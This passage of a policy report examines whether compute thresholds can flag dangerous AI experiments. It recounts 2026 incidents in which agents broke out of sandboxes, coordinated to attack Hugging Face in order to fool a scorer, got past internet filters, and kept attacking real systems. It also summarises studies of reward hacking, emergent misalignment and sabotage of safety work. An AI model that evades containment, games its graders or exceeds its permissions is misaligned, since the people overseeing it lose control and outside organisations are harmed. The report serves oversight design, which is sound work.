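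Heavily trained models may also come from better developers or more recent years, so training compute may not explain all of their advantage. Comparing two open OpenAI models released on the same day avoids most of this problem. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher than the smaller one at every token budget. On a test of scientific programming, it also gained five times as much from each extra token. On another test, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more.

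The main limitation of Ruiloba Portilla's analysis is a shortage of data, especially once he splits the results by training compute, tokens and date. He also leaves out repeated attempts with selection, the method from which Villalobos and Atkinson expected the largest gains. His analysis is therefore fairly good evidence about longer reasoning, but provides little evidence about what someone could achieve by trying an attack ten thousand times.

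AISI's results partly agree with his. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks than older ones, and more reliably, when both had large budgets. Extra inference compute therefore tends to widen the gap between strong and weak models. But newer models are not always trained with more compute, as GPT-5 showed. Ord and Epoch AI still expect the most capable systems to be among those with the most compute.

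The cost of inference offers limited protection because it can fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that the price of reaching a given capability drops fast, even though users pay for inference every time. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of tests falls 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging his data give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. At the 73-fold rate, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost about $14 in a year.

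Developers can also use inference compute to train better models, by repeatedly distilling what a model can do with a lot of inference compute into a new model that needs much less. AlphaGo Zero improved this way over more than a thousand rounds. Ord says that nobody has yet shown this working on that scale for language models. If it did work, each round could use little compute, and a laboratory would notice how much it had used in total only if it added up the compute used to train models and generate data across rounds.

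### Testing with a realistic budget

A reviewer who relies on a capability evaluation needs to know how much inference compute the testers allowed. Villalobos and Atkinson predicted that companies would offer cheap-to-run versions of their models to the public and might use more inference compute internally to get better results. Testers who copy customers' settings could therefore underestimate what the company's own staff can do with the same model.

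No test can cover every possible budget, scaffold and tool. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model's absolute limit is. Outside a laboratory, this involves guessing how much money and skill an attacker has. For an internal experiment, the researcher can state the resources in the plan, including the number of tokens and agents and the tools.

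The testers can also check whether a larger budget would have changed the result. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast success is still rising at the end of a test:

growth = (success at the full budget − success at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

Growth here means the number of percentage points that a tenfold larger budget would add if the trend continued. If a model solves 40 per cent of the tasks with 25 million tokens and 43 per cent with 50 million, its growth is 3 divided by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or about 10 points. The model might then solve about 53 per cent with 500 million tokens, so the testers should not treat 43 per cent as its limit. McFadyen and colleagues count growth below one point as weak. On the hacking exercises, all ten models they examined still had growth above one point at 50 million tokens.

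A laboratory that trains large models can afford to test at such budgets. AISI's set has 71 hacking exercises, with five attempts at each. At $10 per attempt, testing one model would cost about $3,550, although the longest tasks would cost far more.

### Would a threshold on inference compute work?

Training compute cannot rank the risk of experiments that involve no training. Suppose one researcher has the 30-billion-parameter model answer arithmetic questions, and another has 200 copies of it spend a week looking for security flaws, with access to the company's network. The illustrative rule would log both experiments if it used own compute, and send both to the full panel if it used cumulative compute.

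Adding a second threshold, for inference compute, seems like the natural remedy. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the European and American thresholds impose no duties on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance.

Dangerous uses can take little compute. By the usual formula, a hacking attempt of 50 million tokens with the 30-billion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Writing 45 billion tokens of harmless training text with the same model takes 2.7 × 10²¹, or 900 times as much. A threshold low enough to catch the hacking attempt would also catch nearly every batch of generated data and many routine tests. Goemans and colleagues similarly doubt whether cloud companies could detect misuse by watching for unusual surges in inference, since misuse may not use enough compute to stand out.

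Multiplying training compute by the exchange rate would work no better. A hundredfold larger inference budget would raise the figure for Hugging Face's standard one-billion-parameter test model from 2.7 × 10²⁰ to between 2.7 × 10²¹ and 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, enough to trigger a short review. But a model that weak may gain almost nothing from the extra tokens. The correction would have to depend on the model and the task, and a laboratory that knew both well enough to calculate it could use its test results directly.

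Ord suggests a lower training threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy use of inference. He concedes that this would make the rule more complex and less clear. In a laboratory that trains most of its models to reason, the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them, so it would in effect replace the higher one.

In *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference presentation, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call to the model, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. The declared limit would be hard to enforce once anyone can download the model, but a laboratory can enforce it in its own experiments because it controls the computers that run them. The limit needs to cover the whole task, because an agent can call a model hundreds of times. He says that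 the inference compute of agents can far exceed the compute used to train the model. For DeepSeek-R1, whose training compute he puts at 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, matching that figure would take about 47 trillion tokens, or nearly a million attempts at AISI's limit. That much use is possible over a model's lifetime but very unlikely in a single task.

A laboratory could use this idea without choosing a fixed amount of inference compute. The plan for each experiment would state the total token budget, the number of attempts and the tools, and the reviewer would compare them with the conditions of the base model's last evaluation. If that evaluation found nothing dangerous with 50 million tokens per task, an experiment with 5 million tokens and the same tools needs no new test. One with a billion tokens, or with tools the testers never tried, should wait until somebody has tested the model under those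 conditions. The software that runs the model can count tokens and stop the experiment at the declared limit.

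## Which dangers of an experiment do not depend on its compute?

An experiment can stay within its token budget and still do damage. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers during experiments that used no training compute of their own. The models had gained the ability to do this from earlier, large training runs. But the incidents also depended on parts of each experiment's set-up that a FLOP count doesn't include: what the model could reach, what tools it had, what its training had rewarded, and which safeguards staff had switched off.

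A simple formula shows how capability and set-up combine:

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × damage

P(attempt) is the chance that a model tries something harmful during the experiment, and P(success | attempt) is the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Capability mainly affects the chance of success, while the set-up can affect both chances and the amount of damage. Suppose a weak model tries in half of its runs and succeeds once in a million attempts, while a strong model tries in one run out of 1,000 and succeeds half the time. If the damage is the same, the strong model is 1,000 times as risky. If a change in the set-up then makes the strong model try in one run out of ten, its risk rises a hundredfold without extra training.

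### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Copies of the models worked as agents, each in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared service inside the company. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

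METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the answer they needed, and the scorer did not run the check they were trying to get around, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 3.5 per cent took part in the attack. At that rate, a trial with ten agents would have shown no attack about 70 per cent of the time. It would probably have missed the problem even more often, because agents recruited one another. METR also found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. Goemans and colleagues had warned of such a "collective capability", which nobody can predict from the model itself, though they were thinking of models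 used widely across society.

OpenAI has not published a FLOP figure for the internal research model behind most of the attack, but calls it comparable in scale to its product GPT-5.6 Sol. If experiments were sorted by their own compute, the test would have gone to the log. Sorting by cumulative compute would almost certainly have sent it to the full panel, along with every other test of the same model.

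This test was unusual partly because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. METR says that some of those were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can, and agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned. A token limit would therefore have helped, but so would removing the impossible tasks.

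The model's training also mattered. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack but did much less of it. The two models are similar in scale, so scale can't explain much of that difference. This is only rough evidence, because OpenAI has not said how many agents ran each model.

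The safeguards may have mattered most. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the instructions and filters that customers' versions have. It later built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that the usual product set-up could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Both conditions used the same trained model, so the training compute was the same. The figure comes from preliminary experiments on a test modelled on this one incident, so the reduction could be much smaller elsewhere.

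OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

METR's account is limited because its researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data was missing a small part of the activity. Public knowledge of such incidents is also incomplete. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it.

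### An internet connection left open

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs the company reviewed, or about one in 23,500, a model had gained access to real organisations' systems. The six runs belonged to three separate incidents. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six.

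The six runs were much more alike than a random sample would be. All used environments from the same outside company. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company had left a connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the secret it had to find. As in OpenAI's tests, the safeguards that come with released models were off. Checking the network connection before the tests would have been far more useful than ranking the models by size. Anthropic has published no compute figures for these models.

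Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It withdrew part of that judgement in a later assessment, which added a fourth incident from January 2026. The earlier judgement had relied on the models' written reasoning, which often called the internet a simulation. A closer look suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic's researchers restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its run and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence that its surroundings were real was unambiguous.

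An internal model of roughly the same capability stopped by itself when it identified its target as real. This may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. The two similarly capable models may therefore not differ in their tendencies as much as this one stop suggests.

The company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. Both explanations can be true, because the open connection made the incidents possible and the models' recklessness determined how they used it.

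Some tests need the internet, so researchers cannot always close the connection. AISI deliberately gave models access in its tests, and Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do with the connection, which AISI considers a possible cause. A reviewer who asked only whether the models had internet access would have missed the lack of instructions, because everyone already knew about the access.

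### Trouble during training

Training can produce the same behaviour and then strengthen it. OpenAI traces some of what happened in July to reinforcement learning runs in May and June. In one run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents, but it could not open them because the run had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for another way and tried, without success, to reach the internet through the company's shared service.

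In other tasks such attempts worked, and the agents received a reward. This is called reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as its designers intended. One agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and got full credit, which made the same behaviour more likely in future. Over one run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often. OpenAI has not published that run's compute either, but it would have been the same if agents had been rewarded only for doing the tasks as intended.

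On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work with tools on its most capable models. The weak point was again a restriction that the model could evade.

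| Incident | Training or evaluation | What is known of the compute | Main features of the set-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's runs, May and June | Training | No figure | Impossible tasks, and rewards for getting around restrictions |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | No training of its own; a model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol; very long reasoning | Impossible tasks, a shared service, safeguards and monitors off |
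| Anthropic's four incidents | Evaluation | No training of their own; no figure for the models; 10 to 34 hours of work per run | An open connection, no stated limits, safeguards off |
| OpenAI's run of 20 September | Training | No figure | A filter that the agent could get past |

### Six thousand examples of bad code

Training data can also make a model dangerous in ways that nobody intended, even when the training uses very little compute. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not tell the user. They then asked the models about other subjects. On questions the researchers had picked for bringing out the effect, GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. It had given none before the fine-tuning.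 Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, gave such answers about 5 per cent of the time. The rate was much lower on a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

The size of GPT-4o is secret, but the compute for the open model is easy to estimate. If each example has about 500 tokens, the fine-tune covers 3 million tokens, and its own compute is:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

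That is slightly less than one of Baniecki and colleagues' data-mixture tests, which train a model about a five-hundredth of the size.

The control experiments are an even bigger problem for a compute rule. In one, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but users asked for it for a computer security class, and the resulting models did not turn hostile. In another, the researchers used only 500 different examples, repeated to match the original number of training steps, and the effect was much weaker. Both fine-tunes used about the same compute as the original, so a reviewer would have had to read the examples to tell the three apart, and might still not have guessed which would do harm.

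Later studies made the effect stronger and found it in smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Some models gave harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Repairing the damage also takes little compute. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred good examples could restore a model's normal behaviour.

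A hostile answer to a question is much less serious than an attack on a company, and these experiments were harmless as long as nobody used the models for anything else. Such a model would become dangerous if a laboratory later built other work on it without knowing what it had learned.

### From cheating to sabotage

Reward hacking can spread to other behaviour in a similar way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training where such cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

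Adding one line to the prompt, which told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, reduced the other misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent, though the model still cheated. Cheating probably teaches a model to be untrustworthy in general only when it goes against the model's instructions. The researchers had made it easier than normal for the model to discover how to cheat, so the study is better evidence of what can happen in real training than of how often it does.

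Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on a model in the size class of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models. Anthropic's researchers trained the model on 80 reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with the software that runs and scores them) that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training behaved less badly in the hacking simulations, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

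This test was extreme because all 80 environments were faulty, but faulty environments are also common in ordinary training. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in spring 2026, it found problems in over 10 per cent of those in use, including broken tasks, wrong settings and openings for cheating. If each environment takes an equal share of a run's compute, removing a tenth of them cuts the compute by a tenth, or leaves it unchanged if the laboratory trains longer on the rest. Either way, the run would normally stay in the same tier.

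Staff can sometimes undo damage if they notice it early. In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training. A review before the run could not have caught this, whatever measure of risk it used, because the behaviour appeared only during the run.

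### What large training runs contributed

Compute still matters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found several previously unknown security flaws and combined them over several days. A model with half a billion parameters could not have done that, however badly its training had gone, so its chance of success in the formula would have been close to zero.

Incidents vary in how much capability they require. Anthropic's models got in without needing any new flaws, using basic methods such as trying weak passwords. Much weaker models might manage the same if they could keep working for hours. A compute threshold high enough to single out models that discover new flaws could therefore miss less capable but persistent models. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach abilities like those of its July agents soon. As that happens, high compute will become a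 less reliable way to distinguish dangerous experiments.

More compute can also come with better behaviour. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its product safeguards, and Astra never did.

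This is weak evidence that Astra is safe. OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and had been training its models against the same behaviour. A model can get a perfect score on such a test and still misbehave in a new situation. When Anthropic replicated one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Both comparisons suggest that a laboratory can change how often a model attempts harm without making the model smaller. But a larger model is more likely to succeed if it tries, so size is still a reason for care.

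### How the developers chose what to pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that before July the company had concentrated its monitoring on large reinforcement learning runs and models in internal use, which it considered the most dangerous work. But the attack came from an evaluation. Anthropic similarly admits that its months of security improvements missed evaluations, especially those that other companies ran. A rule based on an experiment's own compute would also have overlooked evaluations.

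OpenAI first restricted experiments according to what the model could reach, which was where the failure had just occurred, rather than by their size. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July the company shut down the service that supplied virtual computers for training. It also stopped its most advanced models from running in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could restart.

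In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It then kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. This is a reasonable use of size, because a large run can change a model more than a small one, costs more to repeat, and may produce abilities that the safeguards have never been tested against.

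But size would have been a poor predictor of the incident that led to the pause. The research model was comparable in scale to a product that OpenAI was already selling, and only a small number of staff used it. Holding back the largest run would not have prevented the July attack. The plan to learn from smaller runs first also works only if problems show up in them. A small run should expose a faulty environment as well as a large one would, but it may not expose behaviour that needs a very capable model or hundreds of agents.

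Anthropic used content to decide which reinforcement learning environments to pause. It paused the higher-risk ones for its unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review. Selecting by content lets a developer remove the dangerous part of a run and continue the rest, which isn't possible with compute because compute is a single total for the whole run.

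One weakness of selecting by content rather than size is that somebody has to judge which environments are dangerous. Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could check them, and its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI could identify its largest planned run without making such a judgement.

Both companies applied these pauses to their newest models. They did not need to stop the hundreds of small training tests that a laboratory runs from scratch, because the models those tests produce could not have carried out such an attack. Compute could have ruled out the small tests, but it could not have narrowed the search further.

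## How could compute be combined with other signals?

A laboratory has to combine compute with other information about an experiment to narrow the search further. It can save time by reviewing only the experiments that both signals flag, or catch more dangerous experiments by reviewing any that either signal flags. Suppose a compute rule flags 60 per cent of dangerous experiments and 20 per cent of harmless ones, while a set of questions about the plan flags 80 per cent and 10 per cent. If the two signals' errors are unrelated, requiring both flags 48 per cent of the dangerous experiments and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Accepting either flags 92 per cent of the dangerous experiments and 28 per cent of the harmless ones.

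A second signal adds little if it is wrong in the same cases as compute. The final version of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York's RAISE Act initially had a similar cost floor, which lawmakers removed in March 2026. Cost and compute rise together, so using both is hardly a better measure of danger than using compute alone. According to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the cost floor mainly raises the compute threshold over time. At $19 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ costs $190 million. If prices halve every two years, that run drops below the cost floor after about two years, and from then on the compute needed for a model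 to be covered doubles every two years. Better training methods, however, would be a reason to lower the threshold.

### Eight invented runs

The possible designs are easier to compare when they are applied to the same proposed runs. Suppose a laboratory has a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and testers have found that it could help with serious cyberattacks. The staff now propose eight runs. The example is invented, including the judgement about which runs the review panel ought to see.

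| Run | Own compute (FLOP) | Cumulative compute (FLOP) | Should the panel see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: pre-train a new text model | 3 × 10²⁵ | the same | Yes, it may have abilities no earlier model had |
| B: test a new architecture from scratch | 10²¹ | the same | No, the model will be too weak to do much |
| C: fine-tune the existing model to study misconduct | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ | Yes, the result may be both capable and hostile |
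| D: reinforcement learning on the existing model, with internet tools | 5 × 10²³ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes, it can reach other people's computers |
| E: train a biological model | 10²³ | the same | Yes, it might help someone design a pathogen |
| F: test the existing model's hacking with safeguards off | 0 | 10²⁵ | Yes, it may attack something outside the test |
| G: train a weather model | 2 × 10²⁵ | the same | No, it can only forecast the weather |
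| H: fine-tune the existing model to format tables | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁵ | No, it changes nothing that matters |

A rule requiring review of runs with at least 10²⁵ FLOP of own compute would select A and G but miss C, D, E and F. Lowering the cut-off to 10²³ would add D and E. Lowering it to 10¹⁹ would add C, but would also send every architecture test like B to the panel. No cut-off above zero would catch F.

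With the same cut-off for cumulative compute, the panel would review every run except B and E, and E would be the only hazard it missed. But the rule can't separate C from H. Their totals differ by less than one part in a million, and the difference is meaningless, because ten times as many formatting examples would give H the same total as C. The total for every run on the existing model also depends on a single estimate of that model's compute. If the laboratory found that it had overestimated this figure by 10 per cent, the corrected totals for C, D, F and H would fall below the cut-off, and the panel would review none of those runs.

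### Filter first, then test

Heim and Koessler would require both a large training run and a worrying test result before imposing lasting safeguards. Checking compute first keeps testing affordable. Running AISI's hacking exercises on one model costs about $3,550, nearly twice as much as the chips for run B, so a laboratory that tested the model from every small run would spend more on some tests than on the training.

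How many models the filter covers depends on where the threshold is relative to the largest existing models. Heim and Koessler describe three options. A threshold above those models covers only new ones whose abilities nobody can predict. A threshold at the same level also covers current models, which may already show warning signs. A threshold below them gives a wide safety margin but covers many harmless models. They would also allow a margin of about a factor of ten for future post-training improvements.

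The design works best for run A, because the laboratory can test saved copies of the model during training and drop any precautions that prove unnecessary. For run G, somebody would only need to read the plan, since a weather model can't answer questions about hacking.

The design is much less useful for C, D and F, which start from a model that testers have already examined. Heim and Koessler think minor variations may not need new tests once testers have evaluated the pre-trained model, and C is as minor a variation as H when judged by compute. A tenfold margin wouldn't help either, because lowering the cut-off on own compute to 10²⁴ FLOP still selects the same two runs.

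They also consider effective compute better suited to companies' internal use than to regulation, because a company has the data to calculate it. Effective compute could improve the estimate for A if the laboratory had found better training methods since its last large run, but it would still give C, F and H practically the same figure because all three use the same base model.

### A cut-off that moves, and an index

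Hooker recommends changing both the threshold and what it measures. She argues that fixed limits suit stable quantities, and that governments have used them successfully for speeding and for alcohol in drivers' blood. But training compute is heavily skewed towards a few huge models, and its relation to performance keeps changing. She therefore recommends that auditors concentrate on the 5 to 10 per cent of models that score highest on an index of several measures. Some public policies already use thresholds that adjust. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 per cent of the median, and the United States adjusts a dollar limit in its consumer-credit rules for inflation every year.

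A percentile threshold would make a panel's workload predictable. If a laboratory plans 1,000 runs a month and reviews the top 5 per cent, the panel will have 50 plans to read. Hooker adds that a steady supply of models to audit would help new government safety institutes build expertise, and a company's reviewers would benefit in the same way.

However, a percentile cut-off soon misses known dangers, as does one tied to the laboratory's largest run. The percentile also depends on how many trivial experiments the staff run. If they add another 1,000 tiny tests next month, the panel will read 100 plans instead of 50, even though the laboratory is doing nothing more dangerous.

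Maldonado also wants a definition that changes over time, mainly to keep the legal category small. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, but lawmakers had meant to cover only a handful. She proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would avoid the weakness of a percentile only if the category could grow. If 200 models could each help someone cause mass casualties, a regulator would need more staff rather than a narrower definition.

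The index Hooker has in mind would include tests for the particular risks that worry governments, such as help with biological weapons, and perhaps a general measure of the quality of a model's answers. She also suggests comparing models with others of their kind, so the laboratory would rank E against other biological models rather than against A. Most of these measures require a trained model, so the laboratory could apply them to the base model for C, D, F and H but could not calculate them for A, B, E or G before the run.

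How the laboratory combines the measures also matters. Suppose it marks each plan from 0 to 10 for base-model capability, tools, subject matter and removed safeguards, then takes the average. Run E, with 10 for subject matter and 0 for everything else, would average 2.5 and rank below a routine experiment with 3 in every category. If the laboratory used the highest mark instead, one serious danger would be enough for a review.

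### Rules for the whole developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of individual models. The rules might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a set amount per year on AI research or compute. The duties would focus on how the company works. Some duties, such as protecting research secrets or watching for sabotage by employees, would be unrelated to any particular model.

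One reason Ball and Ramakrishnan give for basing rules on a company's spending is that a threshold on training compute can miss important models. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many leading models at programming and mathematics in 2024, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Another reason is that counting compute raises questions with many possible answers. Suppose the laboratory's existing model designed the architecture that run B is testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a small model based on such a discovery should count as covered because the large one is. They also ask whether a model that keeps learning after release is still in training, in which case its total training compute would never stop growing. A regulator could apply a spending rule without answering these questions.

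Such a rule also removes one incentive to split runs. The same Hyperdimensional essay discusses proposals for data centres to check the identity of customers who use more than a certain amount of compute. A customer could split one training run across three or four centres to avoid the check, though this may be technically difficult. The essay calls the most extreme version, training on millions of personal devices, unlikely. A yearly total for the company would include all the parts, if somebody could verify the total.

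Like revenue, a company's spending is the same for all eight runs. A rule based on it covers E and F, which a threshold on a run's own compute would miss, but the panel can't use it to decide which plan to read first. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave aside narrow systems built for specific tasks, so a small firm that trained only E might not be covered. Their approach is most useful for deciding which companies must have a review process. Regulators could then check whether the process works and leave the choice of cut-offs to the company.

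Goemans and colleagues give examples of company policies that would apply to individual experiments. A company might require staff to get an extra review before letting a model reason for longer, and to test a new scaffold for possible misuse before anyone deploys it. They warn that rules for companies can favor established firms, do little about openly available models, and turn into "box-ticking exercises".

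If a body outside the company set the questions, they could be harder to weaken. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. A government agency would supervise it, and developers could appeal to that agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would stifle development. A common set of questions would also let companies compare their mistakes, though it might take longer to change than one laboratory's form.

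### Systems, agents and cloud services

Goemans and colleagues also propose oversight of systems built on models, of agents, and of cloud services. The first would give some responsibility to whoever builds a product that is much more capable than the model inside it. For agents, they suggest limiting what each one can access, giving it a unique identifier, and setting rules for how agents communicate. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, scan a sample of customers' work for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computing.

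These ideas face serious obstacles in the wider market. It is hard to pick out the few important systems among the many being built, and tests of how groups of agents behave need a lot of improvement. Contracts and privacy laws also restrict what cloud companies can inspect. Most of these obstacles are smaller inside a laboratory, because the same company builds the system, runs the agents, controls the jobs on the chips and can read its own logs.

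All three kinds of oversight therefore suit a single experiment well. For run D, the laboratory could restrict the agents to a list of approved websites, give each agent an identifier so that staff can trace suspicious requests, and alert somebody when one agent contacts another through an unapproved channel. The same precautions would help with F but would do little about E, where the danger comes from what people might later do with the finished model.

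Goemans and colleagues think the methods for cloud services are most promising when combined. If a classifier detected dangerous content and the customer's use of inference compute jumped at the same time, the cloud company might be justified in reading selected logs, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for the work. Requiring both signals makes sense because reading a customer's logs is a serious intrusion. It is much less intrusive for a laboratory to read the logs of its own experiment, so the laboratory could investigate after either signal alone.

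### Quantity limits in other fields

Regulators in other fields also use quantities to decide what to examine. Besides the American limits on contaminants, Heim and Koessler cite two European laws. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to assess their systemic risks. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that process personal data "on a large scale" to carry out an assessment. Member states define that scale differently, mostly by the number of people whose data an organisation handles.

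The platform threshold has a clearer link to harm than a compute threshold. A false rumour or a faulty recommendation reaches more people on a platform with more users, so the size of the harm depends partly on the number of users. A training run doesn't harm more people simply because it uses more operations. The platform rule also applies to a service that already exists, so the regulator can observe how people use it.

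The data protection law is closer to what a laboratory needs, because it considers the kind of data as well as the amount. The cases it lists include large-scale processing of sensitive information, such as health records. The contaminant limits also depend on which substance is in the soil or water. A FLOP total measures only the amount of computation, so the weather model and the text model look equally serious unless somebody also considers what they are for.

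### Compute or four questions

A laboratory could add that information by asking four short questions about every plan:

- Has an evaluation found that the base model could help cause serious harm, or has nobody tested it?
- Will the model have tools that can reach anything outside its sandbox?
- Do the data or tasks involve biology, chemistry, hacking or deliberate misconduct?
- Will the experiment switch off safeguards or train the model to ignore them?

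The panel would review any run that uses at least 10²⁵ FLOP of own compute or is on a dangerous subject. It would also review any run that gives outside tools to a dangerous or untested base model, or removes that model's safeguards. A dangerous base model alone would not trigger a review. If it did, the panel would have to review H and every other fine-tune of the existing model, and the rule would have much the same problem as cumulative compute.

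| Run | Own compute of at least 10²⁵ | Cumulative compute of at least 10²⁵ | Own compute or the questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: text model | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed for its size |
| B: architecture test | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| C: misconduct study | Missed hazard | Reviewed | Reviewed for its subject and removed safeguards |
| D: reinforcement learning with tools | Missed hazard | Reviewed | Reviewed for its tools |
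| E: biological model | Missed hazard | Missed hazard | Reviewed for its subject |
| F: hacking test | Missed hazard | Reviewed | Reviewed for its subject and removed safeguards |
| G: weather model | Needless review | Needless review | Needless review |
| H: formatting | Not reviewed | Needless review | Not reviewed |
| **Missed hazards** | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Needless reviews** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The questions do so well here partly because they were written with these runs in mind, and they can miss dangers in other runs. Suppose a researcher plans a ninth run, which uses reinforcement learning to train the existing model on office tasks in a sandbox that should have no internet access. The safeguards stay on and the subject is harmless, so the run goes straight to the log. But some of the tasks are impossible and the sandbox has a leak, as in several of the 2026 incidents. A rule based on cumulative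 compute would have sent this run to the panel, because it requires review of every experiment on a strong model, including those with dangers nobody thought to ask about.

### What the questions cost

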